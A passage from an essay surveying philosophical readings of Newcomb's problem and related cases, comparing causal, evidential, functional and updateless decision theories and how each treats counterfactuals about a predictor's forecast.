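| 10, Righty | 10, Lefty | 10, Righty | $10 |

Changing the box you take never changes what is in it. Gallow treats the predictor as certain to be right, so only the first and last rows have any probability. If you are 70% sure that you will take Lefty, each act has a utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. The two acts have equal utility whatever your credences, so you have no reason to prefer either. On evidential decision theory, Lefty is worth 100 and Righty 10.

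Most people feel that they should take Lefty, and Gallow tries to explain the feeling away. Learning that you are about to take Lefty is excellent news, because it means each box almost certainly contains $100. If you waver, your confidence that the money is there rises and falls with your inclination. This makes it feel as if you control whether it is there, when you control only your evidence. The mistake is easy to make because, in ordinary life, someone who can change the evidence for a thing can often change the thing itself.

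Gallow's test is to imagine that you can see into the boxes while a friend chooses, but can't communicate with her. Whatever you see, you have no reason to hope that she takes Lefty. Suppose that Lefty costs $80 and Righty is free. A friend who follows evidential decision theory will pay for Lefty, since she expects to net $20 from it and $10 from Righty. But you can see that each box holds $100, so she is wasting $80.

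An evidential decision theorist can accept what the onlooker sees. Once you have looked inside, your friend's choice tells you nothing more about the money, so on either theory you would rather she kept her $80. The theories differ on what *she* should do, since she can't look. She could point out that when the predictor is right, people who pay leave with $20 and people who don't leave with $10. Gallow would answer that each of the payers could have had $100. That is true if we hold the prediction fixed, but whether we should do so is the point in dispute.

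### The choice as an intervention

Another way to keep the prediction fixed is to use a causal graph, which doesn't require ranking worlds. The graph has an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, one chain of arrows runs from the agent's character to the prediction, then to the contents of the closed box, and then to her winnings. Another runs from her character to her choice, and then to her winnings.

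To find out what would happen if she took both boxes, we delete the arrow leading into her choice, set the choice to "both", and recalculate only what lies downstream. The prediction is not downstream of the choice, so it stays as it was. Gallow describes this procedure, called an *intervention*, as considering a scenario where your choice does not depend on its causal past, and then working out what else would change. The essay *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* similarly describes the theory as setting the value of the action in a causal graph and calculating the payoff.

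Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and half of all players take one box. If we learn that a player took one box, we should be 99% confident that it was full. But if we intervene on the graph to *set* her choice to one box, we learn nothing about her character, so the probability of a full box stays at 50%.

Deleting the arrow has much the same effect as Lewis's miracle, since both detach the act from its normal causes. It doesn't require us to believe that real choices lack causes. The graph also makes Elga's criticism less pressing, because we no longer rely on similarity between worlds to keep the past fixed. However, we must already know what causes what to draw the arrows.

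### Causation or counterfactuals?

Oddly, the formula for causal decision theory never mentions causation. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that "counterfactual decision theory" is different from causal decision theory, and better. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, replies that Hedden's preferred theory is the one Gibbard and Harper defended, following a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. On Gallow's reading, nearly all the founders of causal decision theory stated it in terms of counterfactuals.

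They differed over how much is settled about what would happen. Gibbard and Harper's formula requires that there always be a fact about which outcome would result. Gallow shows why with a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If it is neither true that you would lose $99 by taking the bet nor true that you would lose $100, you should have zero credence in both counterfactuals. The formula then gives this terrible bet a utility of zero, the same as declining it.

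Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 by assuming only that there is a fact about what the *chances* would be. His version of the theory uses *dependency hypotheses*. Each is a full account of what the chances would be if the agent performed each of her acts, and she averages over these hypotheses according to how likely she thinks they are:

*U*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*K*) × *V*(*A* and *K*),

where the sum runs over the hypotheses *K*. There are two of them in Newcomb's problem. On one, taking one box would get her $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, and on the other, the amounts are $0 and $1,000. With credences *p* and 1 − *p*, we get the same utilities as before.

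Of the founders, Brian Skyrms came closest to putting causation first. He wanted to avoid relying on unanalysed counterfactuals, so he built his hypotheses from causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence. But Gallow points out that Skyrms accepted the counterfactual versions once he could define the counterfactuals in his own terms.

Lewis thought that the versions differed mainly in emphasis and formulation. Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls finding this view too ecumenical. Listwa (2018), in *The faulty signal problem*, argues that Lewis's method still treats the agent as someone who produces evidence. He prefers Howard Sobel's version, which uses a function like Gallow's "would", because it treats an act as something to suppose.

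All these theorists hold the prediction fixed in Newcomb's problem, but a theory can use counterfactuals without doing so, because some counterfactuals backtrack. If the agent accepts the backtracking counterfactual "if I took both, the closed box would be empty" and uses it in the formula, she will take one box. Spencer and Wells therefore specify that the arrow stands for a non-backtracking counterfactual. In *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, Dorst thinks the problem is more fundamental. He concludes that people attracted to Gibbard and Harper's approach must either accept something much closer to evidential decision theory than they expected or stop using counterfactuals to explain the theory.

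What we hold fixed can also depend on whether we go by causation or by time. In *Morgenbesser's Coin*, Loewenstein discusses a man called Lucky, who bets on tails just before a machine tosses a truly random coin. His bet has no effect on the toss, and the coin lands heads. Most people say that he would have won if he had bet on heads. Many philosophers conclude that we should hold fixed whatever the supposed event does not cause, even if it happens later. Loewenstein disagrees. She thinks that once we suppose a different bet, the random toss has to happen afresh, and the coin might land tails.

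An ordinary prediction avoids this dispute because it comes before the choice. But suppose the predictor uses its forecast only to set the odds, and a random device fills the box, or doesn't, after the agent has chosen. Most people would still say that an agent who took one box and got the million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both. On Loewenstein's view, we can say only that she might have. If most people are right, we need causation to explain these counterfactuals, so we can't also use counterfactuals to define causation.

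### Supposing that a correct predictor was wrong

If we hold a correct forecast fixed and suppose that the agent chose differently, we are supposing that the predictor made a mistake. This looks like cheating if the point of the story is that the predictor doesn't make mistakes.

The reply is that the mistake occurs only in the supposed world. If a forecaster correctly predicts rain, we can say "if it had stayed dry, the forecast would have been wrong" without casting doubt on the forecast or the forecaster's record. According to *Two-boxing is irrational*, Gibbard and Harper accept this consequence even for a predictor they call infallible, meaning one that in fact always predicts correctly. When an agent has taken one box, they hold that "if I took both, the predictor would have predicted that I would" is false.

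Causal decision theorists also don't have to think the predictor is likely to be wrong. The agent may be 99% sure that it has predicted her actual choice correctly. What the other choice would have brought her is a different question from how often the predictor is wrong about people who make that choice.

This reply would fail if a mistaken forecast were strictly impossible, because there would then be no possible world with the same forecast and a different choice. But that impossibility would need an explanation. If the choice somehow causes the forecast, causal decision theorists need not hold the forecast fixed. Otherwise, it is hard to see what rules the mistake out, other than the example's stipulation that it cannot happen.

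### A losing bet against a predictor

Even if the fixed-prediction reading correctly describes what would happen, it may be a bad guide to choice. Spencer and Wells describe a case in which an agent may take one of two closed boxes, A or B, or an envelope containing $40. A predictor, the Frustrater, divides $100 between the boxes. If it predicts that the agent will take A, it puts all the money in B, and if it predicts B, it puts all the money in A. If it predicts the envelope, it puts $50 in each box.

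The boxes always hold $100 between them, so if we hold the prediction fixed, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. A causal decision theorist will therefore always prefer one of the boxes to the envelope, and will usually find it empty. Spencer and Wells think the agent should take the envelope, although they also think she should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

In that case the causal decision theorist only misses out on $40. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a similar case in which he loses money on average. A seller offers him two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

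A box that he buys therefore has only a 25% chance of containing the money. His average gain from buying it is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so he seems better off buying nothing. But let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his credences that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. If he holds the prediction fixed, he should think that box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These sum to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is a half or more. By his reckoning, buying that box has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys it.

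Once the buyer has paid and seen which box he chose, he agrees with the seller that it is 75% likely to be empty, and he regrets buying it. If it is empty, he can truly say that the other box would have had $3 in it. But he could have said the same about the other box whichever one he had bought and found empty.

The seller can also make the loss certain. On Monday, with her prediction already made, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and can't bind himself to refuse. On Monday he forecasts that purchase as he would any other event, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

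Oesterheld and Conitzer argue that the seller only has to predict the buyer's choice better than chance. This is their answer to a possible defense of causal decision theory, that no one could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she thinks he will leave. She then pays out $0.945 on average for each $1 she takes, and he still values one of the boxes at $1.05 or more. They mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds against people. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict it perfectly.

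The buyer could toss a coin that the seller can't predict, but standard causal decision theory doesn't require him to. At best he is indifferent between the boxes, and he may break ties by alphabetical order. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a seller who can see whether he tosses a coin and empties both boxes if he does. Tossing the coin would then *cause* him to lose his dollar, so he won't toss it, and he faces the original offer again.

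Other defenders might call such cases too contrived to matter, or accept the purchase as rational. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that a seller who can profit from causal decision theorists has a reason to seek them out. Accepting the purchase is also harder than accepting two-boxing. In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who gets only $1,000 can say that the opaque box was already empty and she took all the money available, but this buyer could have declined to buy and lost nothing.

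The remaining option is to change the theory, either by giving up two-boxing or by finding a version that keeps it and avoids the loss. Gallow (2020), in *The causal decision theorist's guide to managing the news*, proposes a revision based on the kind of news an act brings. He thinks an agent should ignore news that the world is already good, but take into account news that her act is in a position to make things better. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box brings news of a million dollars that is there whichever choice she makes. In the seller's case, choosing a box is a sign that the other one would have paid more, which looks like news about what the act can do.

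## Letting the prediction change with the choice

On the matching-prediction reading, an agent who took one box and found a million dollars can truly say, "If I had taken both, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would have only $1,000."

### One sentence, two resolutions

Lewis thought that Newcomb's problem calls for the standard resolution of counterfactuals, which keeps the past as it was. The philosopher Terence Horgan disagreed in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). On his *backtracking resolution*, keeping the predictor right matters more than keeping the past exactly the same. So in the closest world where our agent takes both boxes, the predictor expected this and left the closed box empty. *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) describes Horgan's proposal and the debate that followed.

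Each resolution supports a different choice, so Horgan tried to justify preferring one without relying on counterfactuals. The agent is almost certain that the predictor has forecast her choice correctly, and she can be this confident without knowing what she will choose. Worlds where the predictor is wrong are therefore almost certainly not the actual one, and Horgan thought she should ignore them when deciding.

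The philosopher Ellery Eells called this circular. He took Horgan to mean that the predictor would be right whichever act the agent performed, which is already a backtracking claim. Horgan replied that he meant only that her certainty did not rest on any belief about what she would do. That answers the charge of circularity, but a two-boxer can still say that her certainty is about what she will get and not about what she could have got.

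By 1985 Horgan had come to see the debate as a "hopeless stalemate". Two-boxers can point out that, whatever is in the closed box, they would get $1,000 more by taking both. This assumes the standard resolution, but they may deny that they have to defend it without using counterfactuals. Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much, since how to read the counterfactuals is what the two sides disagree about.

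Horgan's essays, which *Against Newcomb* (thiagovscoelho, 2025) quotes at length, also describe the dispute in terms of power. Two-boxers say that, whatever is in the closed box, they have the power to leave with $1,000 more. One-boxers say that they lack the power to make the prediction false, so the only outcomes within their power are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Horgan imagined a hungry prisoner who will die tomorrow. The open box holds a delicious meal. If a perfect predictor forecast that he would take only the closed box, that box holds a note that will free him. Horgan guessed that most two-boxers would "swallow hard and choose one box". Perhaps they would, but the example only raises the stakes, and gives them no new reason to think that taking the meal would deprive them of the note.

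Horgan's *Essays on paradoxes* (2017) collects both articles with a third, in which he concludes that the two choices rest on genuine but conflicting principles of rationality. He would take one box himself because he would rather regret missing $1,000 than regret being someone the predictor expected to take both.

The blogger thiagovscoelho rejects Horgan's starting assumption that the agent is certain the prediction will match her act. The blogger argues that to know this, she must know both the prediction and the act, or know of some mechanism that links them. If the mechanism leaves her deliberation no role, the argument continues, she has no decision to make, and if it gives her deliberation a role, she can't be sure of a match. But we can know that two copies of today's newspaper have the same headline without having read either. The predictor's record may also come from predicting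 people who deliberated just as she does.

### Accepting the statement and still taking both boxes

John Martin Fischer thought two-boxers could avoid the stalemate by granting the backtracking statements. He first made the argument in *The Metaphysics of Free Will* and restated it in *Critical Notice* (Fischer 2001). An agent can perform only acts that continue the actual past. If the million is in the closed box, it is there in every world she can now bring about, and the best of these is one where she takes both boxes. If the closed box is empty, it is empty in all of those worlds, and she still gets $1,000 more by taking both. The argument is about which worlds are open to her, not about what would happen if she chose differently.

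Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, calls the argument ingenious but unsuccessful. Viger and colleagues object that Fischer's reasoning still requires the choice and the prediction to be independent. The difficulty is clearest for an agent who is about to take one box. The million is there, so Fischer would say she is able to take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000. But if she accepts the backtracking statement, she also thinks that taking both would leave her with $1,000. It is hard to see why she should base her choice on what she is able to get instead of what she would get. In a sense, anyone is able to open a safe by dialling the right numbers, but someone who would almost certainly dial the wrong ones should not pay much to try.

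Fischer gives a different answer when the predictor is *infallible*, meaning that it is right in every possible world and not just in every actual case. Only one of the two acts is then compatible with the actual past. The agent doesn't know which, but she would be much richer in the world where she takes one box, so he thinks it is rational to take one. Sobel objected that she has no choice to make, like someone who knows that one of two doors is sealed. Fischer replied that she can still weigh her reasons for choosing each door. Oddly, his view makes whether she should take one box depend on whether a predictor that never makes a mistake *could* make one, and she can't learn that from its record.

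### Conditional probability instead of a counterfactual

Evidential decision theory recommends one box without saying anything about what would have happened. It values an act *A* by

*V*(*A*) = Σ *C*(*O* | *A*) × *V*(*O*),

where *C*(*O* | *A*) is the agent's credence that she will do *A* and get *O*, divided by her credence that she will do *A*. Both are credences about how things actually are. The essay *Can you control the past?* describes this as updating her whole picture of the world on the assumption that she performs the act.

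If the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who choose each act, we get

*V*(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000,

*V*(both boxes) = 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000.

If the predictor has accuracy *q*, the expected value of taking one box is $1,000,000*q*, and the expected value of taking both is $1,001,000 − $1,000,000*q*. These are equal when *q* = 0.5005, so the theory recommends taking one box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The threshold is low because the extra $1,000 is a thousandth of the million.

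The 99% has to be the chance of a correct prediction *given the choice*. The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out that this is different from the chance of a choice given the prediction. Suppose 10,000 people play, and the predictor expects 100 of them to take one box and 9,900 to take both. If 99% of each kind of forecast is right, 99 people take one box as predicted and get the million, but another 99 take one box after being predicted to take both, and they get nothing. One-boxing still pays better on average. But if the predictor expected only one player in a million to take one box, one-boxers would win only about $99 on average, and evidential decision theory would recommend taking both. In response, Horgan stipulated that almost everyone who took one box got the million and almost everyone who took both got $1,000. Craig thinks Nozick's original version already implied this.

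Craig also thinks that listing the outcomes under "prediction right" and "prediction wrong" justifies one-boxing. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer however the outcomes are listed, since the same four outcomes keep the same probabilities. Causal decision theorists can object that the agent's act helps make the prediction right or wrong, so they won't hold its correctness fixed when comparing her acts. If the box is full, for example, she makes the prediction right by taking only that box.

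Two-boxers can accept all of the evidential calculations. Lewis agreed that if he takes one box he will be a millionaire, and that if he takes both he will not. These are indicative conditionals, which concern what is true if the agent in fact acts a certain way. He favored taking both boxes because of a counterfactual, that he would be $1,000 poorer if he took only one.

### Would her past have been different?

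Evidential decision theorists don't need the backtracking statement, but some philosophers have tried to show that it is true. Viger and colleagues start from the idea that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions have to fit together over time. This psychological background shapes her choice and is also what the predictor detects, so it is a common cause of the choice and the contents of the closed box. If a committed one-boxer switched at the last instant, her choice would be irrational because it would not fit her history. They therefore think that if she had taken both boxes, her past would have been different.

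They compare the choice to the follow-through of a golf swing. A follow-through can't change a shot that has already been hit, so an injured golfer might decide to stop her swing as soon as she hits the ball. But she will then hit one bad shot after another, because people can't perform the first half of a good swing on its own.

However, the injured golfer's plan to stop spoils her shot because it affects her swing before she hits the ball. If she planned to follow through but a cramp stopped her arms just after she hit the ball, it would fly equally well. Similarly, a two-boxer can agree that being disposed to take both boxes costs people a million dollars, but deny that taking them costs anything once the predictor has gone. Coherence also leaves open what we should hold fixed. If the committed one-boxer had taken both boxes, either her past would have been different or she would have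 acted irrationally. Viger and colleagues hold her rationality fixed, much as Jackson's speaker on the tall building held fixed her wish to live.

They also imagine a case in which opening the box with the $1,000 usually releases a trap door under the million. They expect few two-boxers to open that box, and think the case is close to Newcomb's problem. But opening the box would *cause* the loss of the million, so causal decision theory also advises leaving it shut.

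Dorst argues that Lewis's own account of counterfactuals makes the backtracking statement true. He takes a reliable predictor to be one that is right in the vast majority of possible worlds close to ours. Taking both boxes is an ordinary act, so the agent does it in some nearby world, and Dorst assumes that the predictor is correct in that world. On that assumption, if she had taken both boxes, the predictor would have forecast it, and Gibbard and Harper's formula recommends taking one box. Dorst doubts that an agent could trust a predictor that she thought was wrong in many worlds like hers.

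But "the vast majority" allows exceptions, and the closest world where she takes both boxes may be one of them. It is an exception on Lewis's ranking, because the past there matches ours, including the forecast, until just before she acts. That world may be very similar to ours even if she thinks it very unlikely that she is in it. She can therefore trust the predictor and still think that its forecast would have been wrong if she had chosen differently.

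Dorst uses another example to show that the past can depend on a choice that does not cause it. Suppose today is your only chance to visit the zoo. If you go, a year ago you were a year away from going to the zoo, and if you don't, you weren't. Your choice settles which was true, but it has no effect on last year. Craig says something similar about a God who knows the future. The choice makes a statement about the future true, and God knows all true statements. An ordinary prediction is different because anyone who looks in the closed box can see whether it is full, while nobody could have observed last year that you were a year away from the zoo.

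*Two-boxing is irrational* begins with an agent who hasn't made up her mind. It would be natural for her to say "if I were to take one box, I would get a million" and bizarre to say that she would get nothing. Causal decision theorists can reply that she should be only as confident of the first statement as she is that the box is full. The paper's main argument does not depend on how they read the conditional. It holds that a two-boxer's aim can only be to get more than she would get by taking one box. The paper then argues that an aim we can state only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to an aim we can state without one.

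For example, suppose a man wants to make more from a deal than his rival would have made. If he thinks the rival would have made $1 million, he now aims to make more than $1 million, which gives him a reason to turn down an easy $900,000 and work for $2 million. A two-boxer who has made up her mind believes that the closed box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone, so she aims to get more than nothing. But she also has to admit that if she takes one box, she will get more than nothing, since all the evidence indicates that she will get $1 million.

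A two-boxer can reject the principle, or she can name another aim, such as taking all the money in front of her. We can state that aim without a counterfactual, and taking one box never achieves it. One-boxers would presumably reply that she should want as much money as possible, rather than just all the money that happens to be there. But then they have to explain how to compare the amounts that the two acts lead to, which is what the two sides disagreed about in the first place.

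The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Viger and colleagues quote, thought that one-boxers could accept their opponents' counterfactual. After taking one box, he might be entitled, under the rules of English, to say that he would have got more by taking both. But before choosing, he would be a fool to ignore the high probability that he would get only $1,000 if he took both.

### Doubles and replicas

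In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, the philosopher John Leslie defends a stronger link between choice and prediction. He imagines crossing a plain and coming to what looks like a giant mirror, but when he pushes against it he feels flesh. The universe is symmetrical and deterministic, and on the other side is a double who does whatever he does. To get a bird killed on that side, he only has to throw a stone at one on his own. His double throws the second stone, so Leslie doesn't cause it to fly, but he can ensure that it does. He calls this *quasi-causing* and thinks it is as good as causing for getting things done.

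A predictor might use a computer model of the agent that runs faster than she does. If she takes the $1,000, the model has already taken a simulated $1,000, and the predictor, having seen this, has left the closed box empty. Leslie says the agent quasi-causes the model's earlier choice. He thinks she would have strong reasons to take only the closed box even if the model were right just 92% of the time.

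When Leslie says he can make certain that his double throws a stone, he means that if he were to throw one, his double would too. This is the kind of counterfactual in dispute. It is true if the universe would still have been symmetrical had he acted differently, but on Lewis's ranking it seems that only Leslie's own half would have changed. Leslie also accepts that quasi-causing works both ways, so his double makes him throw stones just as much as he makes his double throw them. Ordinary control, such as a driver's control of a car, works only one way.

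*Can you control the past?* gives a case where it is even harder to hold the other choice fixed. Two copies of a deterministic AI system are light-years apart and receive the same inputs. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or keep $1,000. Since the copies always act alike, either can make a message appear on the other's whiteboard by writing it on its own whiteboard. A copy that follows causal decision theory keeps the $1,000. For example, if it is 1% confident that the other copy will send the million, it values keeping the $1,000 at $11,000 and sending the million at $10,000.

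The essay objects that $10,000 is the wrong figure, since a copy that sends a million will certainly receive a million. A causal decision theorist can answer that the figure measures what sending the million would achieve, given what the other copy is doing anyway, and is not a forecast of what the sender will receive. But here the calculation includes outcomes in which two identical programs with identical inputs do different things, which is logically impossible, whereas a mistaken prediction in Newcomb's problem is usually only unlikely.

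### Three places to put the choice

The prediction in a causal graph can also change with the choice, depending on which part of the graph we treat as the choice. *Decision theory* compares three variables that an intervention might set.

| What we set | What happens to the prediction | Choice in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's act | It stays the same, because the act does not cause it | Both boxes |
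| The agent's "innards", the physical circuitry that turns inputs into acts | It changes, because the predictor scanned them | One box |
| The output of the agent's algorithm, treated as a mathematical fact | It changes, because the predictor simulated the same algorithm | One box |

Setting one's innards and setting one's algorithm's output can lead to different choices when nobody has examined the agent. Suppose she plays a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Her opponent is Clippy, an AI that cannot scan her brain but may be running the same algorithm. Changing her innards would not affect Clippy, so she defects if she treats her choice as setting her innards. If she treats it as setting her algorithm's output, she cooperates when she thinks Clippy is likely enough to share the algorithm. Functional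 decision theory also treats the choice as the output of a procedure.

In both of the graphs that favour one box, the prediction changes without backtracking because it is an effect of what we set. But we use those graphs to answer a different question from the one we answer by setting the act. If the predictor scanned the agent yesterday, then to ask which internal makeup would be best is to ask what sort of agent it would have been good to be yesterday. A two-boxer can agree that it would have been good to be a one-boxer and still ask what to do today.

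The graphs also require us to know how the predictor works. A reader of the essay described a predictor that only looks at a dot on each player's forehead. Everyone with a red dot has a mental disorder that makes them take one box, and everyone with a blue dot has a healthy brain. Everyone with a healthy brain has so far taken both boxes, so the predictor has never been wrong. The reader still thought that all three kinds of agent should take both boxes, because taking one box would not change the colour of anyone's dot.

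### A different past without backward causation

*Why 1-boxing doesn't imply backwards causation* argues that we can let the prediction match the choice without supposing that the choice caused it. Craig reports that the philosopher J. L. Mackie thought an extreme form of backward causation would justify one-boxing. The essay replies that only one course of events is real, and we construct the alternatives in order to think about them. To construct one, we have to change something, and we are free to change the past. If we change only the agent's last movement, she is the kind of agent that goes left until, at the last moment, she magically goes right. The story is more consistent if we change her past too.

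We construct this story by choosing the act first and then finding a past that fits it, but within the story causes still come before their effects. The agent is someone who will take both boxes, the predictor detects this and leaves the closed box empty, and then she takes both. Similarly, a novelist can decide on the ending first and write the earlier chapters to fit it without making time run backwards in the novel.

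This answers the charge of backward causation, but shows only that we *may* construct the alternative with a different past. The essay supports this by appealing to what "could have happened", but admits that this idea is unclear and that the essay lacks a complete theory of counterfactuals. A two-boxer can also avoid backward causation, by constructing an alternative with the same past. What that alternative requires of the laws of nature is a separate problem.

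### Control or correlation?

*Can you control the past?* argues that the agent in a sense controls the prediction, although nothing she does on Friday can change Monday's forecast from one thing into another. In a deterministic world she can't change the future in that way either. It is already settled whether she will make a sandwich tomorrow, yet we still say that it is up to her. The essay suggests that if she can control the future without changing it, perhaps she can control the past too.

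The comparison overlooks that the sandwich depends on the agent's act, while the forecast depends only on whatever the predictor used to make it. If she died on the way to the kitchen, there would be no sandwich, but if she died on the way to the boxes, the million would still be in the closed box or not, as the predictor had left it.

The essay also suggests rehearsing Newcomb's problem with play money. The agent finds the closed box full whenever she takes it alone and empty whenever she takes both. She tries changing her mind at the last moment, deceiving herself and hitting herself on the head, but the predictor is right every time. Eventually she feels that she can fill the box just by deciding to take it alone.

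This would be better evidence than a good record with other people. She has tried both acts and tried hard to break the link between her choice and the prediction, so she can rule out a predictor that reads only her general character, like the one that always left the closed box empty for Ruth. But the results would be the same whether she controlled the predictions or the predictor foresaw everything she tried.

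The sense of control also weakens as the predictor becomes less accurate. In another of the essay's cases, the predictor is your long-dead great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the two boxes for you in the attic. Under evidential decision theory, taking one box has an expected value of $800,000 and taking both has an expected value of $201,000, so the theory still clearly recommends taking one. But it is much harder to believe that you control what he predicted, so the case for leaving the $1,000 behind has to rest on your choice being evidence of what is in the other box.

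## Asking how the agent responds to an input

An agent who already knows what the predictor did learns nothing more about it from her own choice. In *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take him to town if he will pay her once they arrive. She can't enforce the deal, but she is very good at telling whether he would pay, and she takes only people she expects to pay. The traveller can be left to die because, once in town, he would already know that she had driven him there and so might see no reason to pay.

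Once he is in town, paying can't cause the rescue, and it isn't evidence of the rescue either, because he already knows he was rescued. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, point out that causal and evidential decision theory therefore both imply that he should keep his money. If he knows he will keep it, he can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves him to die.

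The driver forecasts what the hitchhiker would do in town, even if he never gets there. On the response-to-input reading, what he would do is the act his decision procedure returns when given a description of being in town.

### A traveller who can never reach town

Suppose the driver is never wrong about who will pay, and one traveller never pays anybody. She leaves him in the desert because he wouldn't pay in town. But Leong (2018) observes in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* that supposing he is in town contradicts the story, since a driver who is never wrong would not have taken him there. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we could prove both that he would pay in town and that he wouldn't.

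We could avoid the contradiction by letting the driver make rare mistakes. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, picks up any traveller if she draws 1, and otherwise judges perfectly. Even if she drew 120, we can easily imagine that she drew 1 and the traveller reached town. Leong rejects this solution because an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one.

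The hitchhiker himself has little reason to do so. In Leong's version, he loses 1,000,000 units of utility if he stays in the desert and 50 if he pays, so paying is the better policy unless the driver picks up more than 99.995% of the people who won't pay. But an account of what a perfect predictor predicts should also work in cases where a small error does harm.

Leong's own solution is to separate a situation from the input that describes it. For the hitchhiker, it works as follows:

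1. List the situations that the story allows, leaving blank whatever depends on the traveller's decision procedure. There are three: he has just met the driver, he has arrived in town, or she has left him in the desert.
2. For each situation, write down what the traveller would observe in it. The rules of the story count as part of what he observes.
3. Label the situations 1, 2 and 3, and match each set of observations to its number.
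4. Treat a decision procedure as a function that takes one of these numbers and returns an act. For the number 2, "always pay" returns "pay" and "never pay" returns "don't pay".
5. Define the driver's prediction as whatever the traveller's procedure returns for the number 2.

The driver gives the traveller who always pays a ride to town, where he loses 50. She leaves behind the traveller who never pays, and he loses 1,000,000. He can never be in town with this driver, but we can still give his procedure the number 2 as input without contradiction.

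Asking how the agent responds to an input also makes sense of a commitment such as "I will never pay in town". Leong doubts that a commitment about an impossible situation means anything, because all contradictory situations seem to be the same. The commitment is much clearer as a rule for responding to certain observations. The traveller might even make those observations one day, if he is wrong about the driver.

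If several sets of observations describe the same situation, the agent may respond differently to each. Someone might pay if he arrives in town by day but not if he arrives at night, so there is no single answer to what he would do "in town". Leong proposes describing the situations in more detail.

After writing the essay, Leong noticed that *updateless decision theory* already did something very similar. Its policies specify how an agent should respond even to observations that the agent could not consistently make.

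### Choosing an output or a whole policy

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) introduced updateless decision theory by asking readers to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. You have your own source code and a string of data that represents all your memories and sensations, and you decide which string to output. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that the theory is "updateless" because the agent looks for the policy that is best according to its *prior* beliefs, the ones it had before making any observations.

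*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes two versions of the theory. In the original, the agent chooses an output for the input it has received, while in the later version it chooses a policy, which assigns an output to each possible input. The difference can matter when, for example, two copies of an agent win a prize only if they open different doors, and one copy sees a red card while the other sees a green one. An agent that chooses only its response to red has to guess how its copy will respond to green, but a policy such as "left for red, right for green" specifies both responses.

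Functional decision theory works with outputs too. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by a formula close to the one for causal decision theory. Simplifying their notation, the agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

𝔼[*V* | do(*F*(*x*) = *a*)],

where *V* is utility, *F* is her decision procedure, *x* is the input it has received, and "do" stands for an intervention on a graph. In causal decision theory, the intervention is on her physical act instead.

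The two theories also use observations differently. When a causal decision theorist arrives in town, she rules out every possibility in which she is still in the desert. A functional decision theorist uses the same observation only to decide *which* output to set, namely the one for being in town. She still counts the possibility that the driver left her behind. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, the fare is $1,000, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. If she is equally accurate about people who would pay and people who wouldn't, the values are

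*U*(pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990,

*U*(don't pay) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000.

According to the theory, she should therefore pay, even though she is already safe. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares recommend not taking the extra $1,000 in the see-through version of Newcomb's problem.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) gives an example of why choosing a policy may not be enough. A researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and an AI trading system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. He releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing. But a system that always refuses never faces the demand, so refusing is the better policy, and even a causal decision theorist would choose it in advance.

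Suppose the researcher makes his prediction from a stolen copy of the system's original source code. The system can still change its own program, but not the copy. If we consider only what a new policy would cause, the prediction stays the same, and under causal decision theory the system should again pay. To favour refusal, we have to suppose that the stolen code would also have given a different result.

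### Supposing that a function returns something else

On the response-to-input reading, the driver only has to find out what the traveller's procedure returns. This is an ordinary question about a function, like asking what a calculator will show for 6,288 + 1,048. The traveller wants to compare two acts, so he also has to ask what would happen if his procedure returned the act that it does *not* return.

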